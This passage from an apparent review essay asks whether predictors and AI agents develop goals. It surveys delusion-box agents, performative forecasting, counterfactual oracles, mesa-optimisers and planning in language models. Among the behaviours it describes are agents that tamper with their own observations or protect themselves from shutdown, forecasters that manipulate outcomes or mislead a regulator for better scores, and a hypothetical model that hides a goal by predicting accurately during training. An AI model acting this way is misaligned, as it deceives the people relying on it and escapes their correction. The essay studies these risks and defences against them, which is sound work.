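The connection fails where the argument switches from ranking computations to ranking states of the world. To choose a computation, a machine has to rank computations by their effect on its answer. It can do that without ranking states of the world by their usefulness for goals it might have one day, which is what keeping its options open requires. Claude came close to this objection early in the conversation, when it asked why an intelligence without goals would care about its future preferences. DL answered that uncertainty about the future is undeniable. That is true, but the uncertainty affects the choice only if the present scorer gives some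 weight to what the machine will want later, as with the cup-making agent.

Keeping options open can be worse for some goals, because gaining power uses time and energy, and the later goal might be to have used as little energy as possible. Claude also called keeping options open "strictly dominant", but that would require it to be never worse and sometimes better, whatever the later goal is.

If a predictor can run experiments and its score depends on a long series of forecasts, it has reason to acquire computers and sensors, and to stop anyone from switching it off. The argument for power-seeking has some force here, but it requires that the predictor's actions affect the world and that its score depend on future forecasts. Neither condition follows from having to choose what to compute.

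### Four agents and a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined what happens when an agent can get a high score by tampering with its own senses. They gave several versions of AIXI a "delusion box", a device that sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent writes to alter its observations. The versions differ in what they score and how they weight the future.

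A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists and r is the average reward available without it, Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will start using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). For an average reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

A goal-seeking agent scores a point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point's value halves with each step of delay. Suppose the box can produce those observations in two steps, while actually reaching the goal takes ten. The agent will then use the box if the probability that the box works exceeds 2^(2 − 10), or about 0.4%.

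A prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something simple forever, so its predictions are always correct. This replaces everything it sees, so it can no longer observe the world, whereas a reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only its reward and can keep observing the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent does the reverse. Its score is measured at one distant time, and is higher the less probable its initial beliefs made its whole history of observations. It therefore looks for observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The agent can mostly predict the output of a program it wrote itself, so it scores higher by turning the box off and observing the world.

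These results are less secure than theorems. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments", and Hibbard objected that the arguments are not complete proofs. The knowledge-seeking result covers an agent that already knows how its environment works, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard's later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box cannot produce truly random observations. If it could toss a fair coin, a hundred tosses would make the agent's history 2^100 times less probable, so the agent could get an excellent score by watching the coin and learning nothing.

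*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents the knowledge-seeking agent as needing no teacher, because its only aim is to explore its world completely. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau acknowledged that this version works only in a world without chance events. A successor agent from 2013 measures how far an observation changes its beliefs. If every hypothesis already implies that a coin is fair, a toss changes no beliefs and earns the agent nothing.

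In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau and his co-authors prove that the successor learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. This would be an advantage in a predictor-scorer agent, whose forecasts about untaken actions otherwise go unchecked. The successor also avoids traps it could never leave. The only experiments with it were on toy problems.

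Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, since it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. That is a fairly weak recommendation. When they let the environment rewrite the agent's code, all four agents gained a reason to protect themselves. To survive, the prediction-seeking agent must watch for threats, but watching the world leads to wrong predictions. The knowledge-seeking agent must survive to keep choosing informative actions, and its design includes no concern for the people whose laboratories or computers it might find useful.

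### The dark room

Critics have raised much the same objection to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of the brain which says that living things perceive and act in ways that keep surprise low. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the creature's model gave to what it senses. A creature that wanted to avoid surprises could apparently just find a dark room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

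Friston replies that surprise depends on the model. A creature keeps down H(s | m), its average surprise given its model m, rather than H(s), the variability of its sensations, which is lowest in the dark room. Suppose its model gives each hour a 90% chance of being light and a 10% chance of being dark. Outdoors, where those odds are right, its surprise averages −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. In the dark room its surprise is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, every hour, so it leaves. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a 99% chance has a surprise of only 0.01 there, so it stays.

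Learning complicates the reply. Suppose the first creature's expectations carry as much weight as ten hours of experience, nine light and one dark. After 90 hours in the dark room, it would give darkness a 91% chance, and its surprise would be about 0.09, lower than it was outdoors. It will keep trying to leave only if some of its expectations don't adapt to the evidence.

Friston's supporters accept that creatures have such expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the example of an aversion to dehydration, which natural selection can build in as a prior belief. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents with preferences from agents without them, and attributes the escape from the dark room to the preferences. But if a creature acts to fulfil an expectation and keeps it despite contrary evidence, that expectation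 works as a utility function. The supporters' reply may explain why animals leave dark rooms, but it also implies that an artificial predictor would need a source of preferred sensations, and an engineer who supplied them would be writing a scorer.

In the dialogue, Thornton worries that the principle becomes true by definition if a creature may have any model at all. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the fit survive and survival shows fitness. Clark finds the principle illuminating but perhaps too accommodating, since it fits so many ways of life. Sun and Firestone revived the problem in 2020, drawing a response from Seth (2020) and others. A review of the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* repeats Friston's answer, this time in reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

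### Empowerment and recent tests

Some recent work goes further and argues that capable agents seek control for its own sake. It uses a quantity called empowerment, the most information an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. An agent with four actions has two bits of empowerment if each action reliably leads to a different room, and zero if they all lead to the same room.

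Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning through every possible future. For a plan of one step, their result is roughly

estimated empowerment = I − D,

where I is the information that the action carries about the next state, and D measures how far the agent's prediction of its own behaviour is from the best policy. As Self-AIXI learns, D falls to zero and the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal agents maximise empowerment, and that even an AI scientist with no motive except curiosity might seek power.

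The formula doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose the agent is locked in a cell with two buttons, each of which turns on a different light, so that I is one bit. If D starts at 0.4 bits, the agent's estimate of its control rises from 0.6 bits to 1 as it learns, but its actual control hasn't changed, because it is still locked in with the same two buttons. Self-AIXI also maximises reward, so even a sound version of the result wouldn't directly cover a machine that only predicts. The paper contains no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power.

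*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines an agent as a system that balances curiosity against empowerment. It argues that large models are likely to become agents during training because this objective is a smooth function, which a neural network can approximate easily. This shows at most that a network could represent the objective. It gives no reason why training for accurate prediction would select that objective over other smooth functions. Kapelko admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

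In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) ran experiments on a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters that predicted a few wavy signals. The network's output altered one of them, and Ye tested whether the network's internal state recorded when it was acting. Extra training taught it to record this. After Ye ended that training and ran the network for another 5,000 steps, a classifier could still read the record correctly 94.9% of the time. In a comparison network, where noise with similar statistics replaced the actions, accuracy fell to 53.9%, close to guessing. The record seems to have lasted because it helped with prediction.

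A predictor that experiments would probably need such a record to work out what its actions do. But in this test fixed random weights produced the actions, so the network could not choose them to improve its accuracy. It could learn that it was affecting the signal without learning to make the signal easier to predict.

Csaky (2026) proposes a more relevant series of experiments, on agents that have limited resources and act out of curiosity. Curiosity here means seeking progress in learning, so these agents, like Orseau's later agent, should not be attracted to pure noise. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet report results.

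*MISR* (2024) had frontier language models explore an unfamiliar computer system, either to answer particular questions or to prepare for later ones. This tests whether a model can work out what it doesn't know and find it out, which a predictor that runs experiments would have to do. But in both versions the instructions gave the models a reason to explore, so the results can't show whether they would have explored without those instructions.

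## A forecaster whose answers change the outcome

A predictor that only answers questions can still change the world if people act on its forecasts. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about such a machine, the Predict-O-Matic, whose makers want only accurate answers. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a LessWrong post that looks for actual cases, quotes a line from the story: "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." Because the machine minimises its errors over the long run, the story's narrator comes to fear that it will push people into whatever condition is easiest to predict, however miserable. The post also describes a forecast that may have defeated itself. In 2014 a projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015, assuming no further intervention, helped prompt the international response that kept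 it from coming true.

Some forecasts help cause the outcomes they predict. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a steady rate, and chip makers adopted the trend as a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not follow the trend. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices. When the AI always predicted two boxes, people moved towards taking two, so its accuracy rose even though it had learned nothing. When it always predicted one box, their behaviour hardly changed.

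Researchers call a forecast performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it.

### A bank run with two correct forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes a machine's estimate of the chance of a bank run. If the published estimate is below 50%, most people stay calm and the true chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or more, people hurry to withdraw their money and the true chance is 90%. The machine could therefore honestly give either 5% or 90%, because publishing either estimate makes it accurate.

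The logarithmic rule doesn't treat them equally. When a forecast q comes true, its expected loss is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is about 0.20 at 5% and 0.33 at 90%. A forecaster that chose its answer by the expected loss, including the effect of the answer on depositors, would publish 5%.

That suits the depositors, but only because calm is more predictable than panic in this example. If a high forecast made a run 99% likely, publishing 99% would give a loss of about 0.06, so the same forecaster would publish it and cause the run. It would be pursuing predictable outcomes, a goal nobody had written down, and it could do so just by publishing forecasts.

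A prediction market can instead reward traders for making an unlikely event happen. Suppose a market pays traders the logarithm of the probability they give to what happens, minus the logarithm of the previous trader's probability. If the price is at 5%, a trader who leaves it there earns nothing. A trader who moves it to 90%, and thereby starts the run, earns about 2.4 on average. In Demski's story, people with influence also bet on something unlikely and then make it happen.

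If publishing a forecast changes the outcome, there may be no correct forecast to publish. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would always make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a condition under which at least one forecast stays correct after publication. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the argument in its simplest form. The true chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if it changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal at some forecast. Simon added that an election forecast could be correct and still cause the defeat of the candidate who would have won without it.

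The condition fails if the government guarantees deposits whenever the forecast reaches 50%. A low forecast might then lead to a 90% chance of a run and a high one to a 5% chance, so no single forecast is right. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can still make forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests by picking them partly at random. For the bank, the algorithm could publish 49.9% about 53% of the time and 50.1% otherwise. Runs would then happen about half the time, so the forecasts would look accurate. But anyone who knew how depositors and the government react could predict runs far better, since a forecast of 49.9% leads to a run 90% of the time. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

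### What the training rewards

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a forecaster can get a good score. It can learn the world as it is, or it can steer the world towards outcomes that are easier to forecast. Which of these a trained system does depends on whether its training gives it credit for steering.

Suppose the forecaster covers many similar banks, and consider what different kinds of training would produce from different past records.

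| Training | Past records show runs at 20% of banks | Past records show runs at 60% of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the past records once | Publishes 20%; true chance 5% | Publishes 60%; true chance 90% |
| Retrain on the new outcomes each year | Settles at 5% | Settles at 90% |
| Select for the lowest long-run loss | Settles at 5% | Settles at 5% |

Training on past records doesn't reward a forecaster for influencing outcomes, because those outcomes are already fixed. Retraining makes the forecasts match the outcomes they help cause, but it doesn't involve comparing a loss of 0.20 with a loss of 0.33. It therefore settles on whichever self-fulfilling forecast is nearer to the starting record, even if that outcome is harder to predict. If high forecasts made runs 99% likely, selecting forecasters for their long-run score would produce 99% in both columns, while retraining from the 20% record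 would still settle at 5%. On Shah's account of goal-directedness, this is a reason to ascribe the goal of predictability only to the forecaster selected for its long-run score.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, work out the difference for a coin that responds smoothly to the forecast. If its chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%, publishing 70% makes the true chance 74%, publishing 74% makes it 74.8%, and repeated retraining settles at 75%, where forecast and truth agree. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 83%. It raises the true chance to only about 77%, so it is wrong by nearly seven points, but it also makes the flip more predictable, which lowers the expected squared error by more than the seven-point gap adds.

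Perdomo and colleagues call the 75% forecast performatively stable and the 83% forecast performatively optimal. They prove that retraining converges if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and the world doesn't respond too strongly to the forecast. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. With the deposit guarantee, for example, it would alternate between 5% and 90%.

Ordinary neural-network training treats outcomes as given and adjusts a model to reduce its error on them, so the model might not learn to steer them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with deliberately simple tasks in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a system repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for the current step was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of the numbers removed all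 the randomness from the other at the next step, so the system could make its next prediction easier by making its current one worse.

Systems given only ordinary training almost never made their own targets easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of the resulting systems did make their targets easier, especially in large populations, although the loss function was the same. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 had easier targets, so it scored better and the selection step copied it.

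Another task offered a choice between cooperating and defecting. Defecting always gained half a point immediately but lost a full point at the next step. The researchers set the learners to value only the immediate reward, so they should have defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without any selection among learners. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the reward from having cooperated one step earlier. It therefore credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had caused, an error similar to the predictor's error about the night shift in the factory's records.

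Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate. It also made users' interests change more and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence would benefit another. This mostly worked in the simple tasks but failed in the recommender.

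The experiments used tiny systems in worlds built to make influence easy, so they can't show how strong the effect would be in a large predictor. They do show that engineers can introduce a reward for steering outcomes without changing the loss function. A company that keeps whichever deployed forecaster has the best record also selects by long-run score, though more slowly.

*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers whether Demski's machine might not steer outcomes, because its model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic without the machine treating it as itself. This would matter for a system that planned its own influence. But the learners in Krueger's tasks had no model of themselves, and selection favoured the influential ones anyway.

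Training only on past data does not guarantee that a forecaster won't use its answers to influence outcomes. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a model might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, or might generalise from historical data in a way that makes it use its influence once people act on its forecasts. Scientist AI, a more recent proposal for a predictor without goals, aims for consequence invariance, which means that the training objective never depends on the effects of a forecast.

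### Whether proper scoring rules still reward honesty

A forecaster that chooses only between self-fulfilling forecasts at least tells people the truth. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the best-scoring forecast usually isn't self-fulfilling. In their own version of the bank run, the true chance responds smoothly to the published chance p:

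f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper grades its machine by squared error. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The left part is the forecast's inaccuracy, and the right part is the outcome's unpredictability. A proper scoring rule works in ordinary forecasting because the forecaster can reduce only the inaccuracy. Here the forecast affects both. Publishing 10% or 90% gives a loss of 0.09, all of it from unpredictability. The machine gets its best score by falsely declaring a run certain. Publishing 100% raises the true chance of a run to 94.6%. This adds about 0.003 in inaccuracy but reduces the unpredictability to 0.051, for a total loss of 0.054.

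Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are some cases where the forecast affects the outcome and the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate. This holds even when only one self-fulfilling forecast exists and the true chance moves less than the forecast does. If the true chance depends on the forecast through a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the true chance, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. But the error is limited. With two outcomes and squared-error scoring, if each percentage point added to the forecast moves the true chance by a fifth of a point, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most ten points.

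For yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the rule has to penalise mistakes very unevenly. If the truth can move as much as the forecast does, and the permitted error is 0.01 on the researchers' scale, a small mistake near a probability of two thirds is penalised about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. Training with such a rule might make a system careless about probabilities near one half. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, so the forecaster is approximately honest but still has a reason to steer the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a class of rules that does discourage manipulation in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasting.

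With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and found an average straight-line distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities. They suggest training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, such as repeated retraining. These methods lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, but which honest forecast they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point.

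### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, whose argument for orthogonality relied on an oracle, has also proposed a way to stop an oracle from benefiting from its influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call it the counterfactual oracle. It works like this:

1. The oracle gives an answer, and a random device occasionally hides that answer from everyone.
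2. If the device hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads it.

The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to report what would happen if nobody read it.

In their experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but stayed well above zero for the ones people read. (A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but nothing in the training rewarded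 it.)

A counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, can do harm without any intention to manipulate. Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 60% if nobody read the forecast. The oracle reports 60%, depositors read it, and the chance rises to 90%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the oracle describes the wrong world, since anyone reading the answer knows that somebody has read it.

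The objection is weaker when the forecast is meant as a warning. The Ebola projection was useful because it described what would happen if nobody reacted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about oracles that identify future risks, where people want the predictions to turn out false.

Hiding answers also has practical drawbacks. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred. People whose answer is hidden can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this and report what would happen after they read the second oracle's answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must still test the treatment when the answer is hidden. The grading system must also resist tampering. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers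 are hidden only in an imagined world that the machine uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This limits what it can persuade people to do, but the bank-run forecaster can still change the outcome even if its only possible answers are "5%" and "90%".

### Making predictors compete

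People could also request a separate forecast for each way they might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this restores a single correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. For example, a forecast of many Covid cases may lead to social distancing, which keeps cases low. Separate forecasts for a population that distances and one that doesn't can both be right.

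But the forecaster can influence which response people choose. Suppose a regulator can either guarantee a bank's deposits, which gives the bank a 50% chance of surviving, or lend it money, which gives it a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the regulator to guarantee the deposits and gets an average logarithmic grade of −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the guarantee a 20% chance of success, the regulator lends money instead. The bank's failure is then easier to predict, which raises the forecaster's average grade to −0.56. Because the regulator never tries the guarantee, nobody discovers the lie. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm devised an example with these probabilities in 2010. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive to lie when one forecaster advises someone who always takes the best-looking action.

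Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and subtracting the average grade of the others from each one's grade. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, every predictor's grade rises equally and the gains cancel. The regulator also believes the most favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor lies about the guarantee and the other is honest, the regulator still chooses the guarantee, and the honest predictor scores about 0.22 while the liar scores about −0.22. If both tell the same lie, each scores zero, and either could gain about 0.22 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can give predictors this incentive to be honest.

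Hudson tested zero-sum scoring with eight actions, eight outcomes and a small network that supplied the true probabilities. The training deliberately rewarded predictors for influencing the choice of action. Without zero-sum scoring, the predictors became more accurate about whichever action the user took, but their accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user did better. Zero-sum scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and in one version it did so faster than training in which predictions had no influence on the outcome.

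The proofs assume that the predictors know the same things, and the experiments are only a small test of what happens when they disagree. The main theorem also gives predictors only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. Finally, each action must be described in enough detail that the predictor can't influence how it is carried out. If someone asks which restaurant to visit without specifying the meal, the predictor can still influence what they order.

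The method works poorly for bank runs, because no single person decides what the depositors do. The chance of a run if most depositors withdraw their money is nearly 100% by definition, so knowing it doesn't help anyone decide whether to withdraw.

### Removing the choice between honest answers

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail even with conditional forecasts. One of their two remedies rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, with an additional reward for accuracy. This requires someone to define a good result, which brings back the problem of specifying a scorer.

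Their other remedy grades only the gap between the forecast and the probability that the forecast brought about. It keeps the (p − f(p))² term of the squared-error formula and drops the unpredictability term. Both 5% and 90% then get a perfect grade in the original bank-run example, so the forecaster gains nothing by favouring the easier one. Nobody observes f(p) directly, but one can estimate the squared gap from pairs of independent outcomes that followed the same forecast. Each outcome y is coded as 1 or 0, and (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is averaged over many pairs. This could work for a forecaster covering hundreds of similar banks, but a single bank has only one outcome.

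Even with perfect grading, something must determine whether the forecaster publishes 5% or 90%. Heitzig considers this choice the real danger, because a capable system could learn to use it for its own ends. He accepts that forecasts influence outcomes, since people consult oracles to act on what they learn. His oracle publishes a range of probabilities determined by a rule, so it has no choice about what to publish.

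In the simplest version, the oracle starts the range with the chance of a run if it gives no answer. It adds the chance that would result from publishing that number, then the chance that would result from publishing the second number, and continues until further steps add nothing outside the range. If the chance with no answer is 20%, publishing 20% would lower it to 5%, and later steps stay between those numbers, the answer is "5% to 20%". The true chance will fall within the range, however people narrow it down, if they react to the range no more strongly than they would to some number inside it.

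If the unprompted chance is 60%, the same rule gives "60% to 90%" and the depositors run. The rule stops the oracle from choosing a panic but doesn't prevent one. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which here would give "5% to 90%", too wide to be much use to a depositor. Both versions need estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never publishes, and Heitzig leaves open how to make these estimates when outcomes are observed only for the published answer.

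## Language models trained to predict text

Large language models are the most capable predictors built so far. During most of their training, they can't influence what they predict, because the text already exists. Engineers divide the text into tokens, words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and this forecast is scored by the logarithmic rule. Whatever the model predicted, it then receives the real token and predicts the one after it.

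A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Companies turn base models into chatbots by training them to imitate good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text itself and gets a reward that depends on what it wrote. A goal found in a chatbot could therefore come from the later training, and only tests on base models can show what prediction produces by itself. (Even these are not a perfectly clean test, since recent training data includes text that chatbots wrote.)

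Suppose a base model is continuing a letter from a manager who wants to open a paperclip factory. To predict the letter well, it may have to represent the manager's goal, as a biographer represents a general's goals. It may also have to plan, by choosing a later word first and then earlier words that lead up to it. It could do both without having a goal that persists across contexts. A persistent goal would also affect how the model continues letters from people who want something else, for example by making those letters favour paperclips.

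### Whether prediction could produce a goal

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could create a goal that nobody wrote. Training searches for network settings that get good grades, and it might find a network that does its own search, comparing possible outputs by an internal standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its standard a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective has to produce good grades only on the training data, so it may favour very different outputs elsewhere. In the worst case, the network has a goal about the outside world and predicts accurately only so that training won't change that goal. The predictor would then contain a second scorer, which engineers couldn't read directly.

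Small networks do learn to run optimisation procedures. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on lists of paired numbers. Suppose each pair follows the rule y = wx, with a different w for each list, and the network has to supply the missing y for a new x. Gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, can start from w = 0 and repeatedly adjust w to reduce the squared error. With a step size of η, its first step gives

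w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for x is η Σ (x × xᵢ) × yᵢ.

Attention layers combine information from different positions in a transformer, and a simplified one can calculate this sum. It compares the new x with each earlier xᵢ and adds up the yᵢ, weighted by those comparisons. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, successive steps give w = 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained single-layer networks made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. In later work, they found related procedures in small transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence.

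These networks arguably fit Hubinger's definition, since they carry out a procedure that improves an internal score. But the score measures only how well w fits the current list, and the procedure starts again with the next list. It doesn't compare ways of changing the outside world. The result makes learned optimisation more plausible, but it isn't an example of the goals that worried Hubinger.

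In 2022, a researcher writing as janus proposed that a base model is better understood as a simulator. The same model can continue letters from two opposing generals, giving each suitable aims. On this view, the goals belong to the characters and not to the model, just as the goals of real armies don't belong to the laws of physics.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A model of human writing may therefore not be limited to roughly the writers' abilities, though the simulator view might suggest such a limit. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Its author may have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633, but the model gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, scientists can write down an experiment's result after observing it, while a model would have to work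 it out from the description of the method.

Yudkowsky's point is about ability, and it bears on goals mainly through the argument that a good enough predictor has to steer its own thinking. A base model has limited room to do this during training, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token and can't run an experiment to find out what comes next.

The argument for goal-agnostic predictors, also from 2023, is meant to apply even to a predictor that is a very powerful optimiser. A system is goal agnostic if it has no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world. An ideal predictor's utility function rates its predictions given the text so far, so it gives the predictor no reason to change the world. With a suitable prompt, a goal-agnostic predictor could still produce a character that has strong preferences about the world and is therefore not goal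 agnostic.

One reason to expect this of base models is that an unconditional preference would usually make predictions worse. Suppose "paperclips" has a 0.1% chance of being the next word at some point in a baker's diary. If a model gave it 5% and scaled down every other probability to match, its average grade there would fall by

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.95) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.05) ≈ 0.046.

That error is large by the standards of modern training, which would tend to remove it if it occurred often. But a model that gave honest probabilities throughout training, and favoured paperclips only in response to some event after training, would have no higher training loss. Hubinger's worst case is a model like this. Supporters of goal agnosticism need a further argument to rule it out, such as that an unused goal would take up part of the network without improving its predictions. That argument makes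 such a goal less likely, but it doesn't show that training can't produce one, especially if the same part of the network also helps with prediction.

Goal agnosticism would also leave serious dangers. People could prompt the predictor to produce a harmful character. Even when given a harmless request, a powerful system with no preferences about the world would have no reason of its own to check for irreversible side effects.

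### Choosing a word before reaching it

A predictor may have to look ahead even though training scores it one token at a time. For example, if the next noun after "Someone who handles financial records is" has an 80% chance of being "accountant" and a 20% chance of being "bookkeeper", the right probability for "an" is 80%. The model can work this out by first estimating how likely each noun is.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used sentences like this to test Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They define planning as having a representation of a later word that causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that suit it (backward planning). Finding information about a later word inside the model isn't enough to show planning, because a program that always outputs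 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs without planning them.

The smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen found features (patterns of activity inside the models) that represented words such as "accountant". Switching these off made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed to choose "an", making the features five times as strong greatly improved its performance.

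The base versions of these models did slightly better than the versions with later training at choosing between "a" and "an", but worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on simple arithmetic. This comparison measured only performance, but it suggests that a model can learn to look ahead in this way from prediction alone.

Writing rhyming poems requires planning further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. They approximated parts of the network using 30 million features, many of which represent recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affected one another. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the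 model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison.

To confirm this, the researchers changed the features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model restructured the line to end in "habit". In the poem they examined most closely, replacing the planned words with "green" worked only when they did it at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

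This is strong evidence of planning in some poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. They got a satisfying explanation from the method for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after it learned to predict text, so we can't tell from these poems what prediction alone produces.

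*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test that includes base models. It covers 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, all but one of which were available in both a base version and a version with later training. To change a planned rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, the researchers took the average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then added the result to the model's activity at a single position near the end of the first line.

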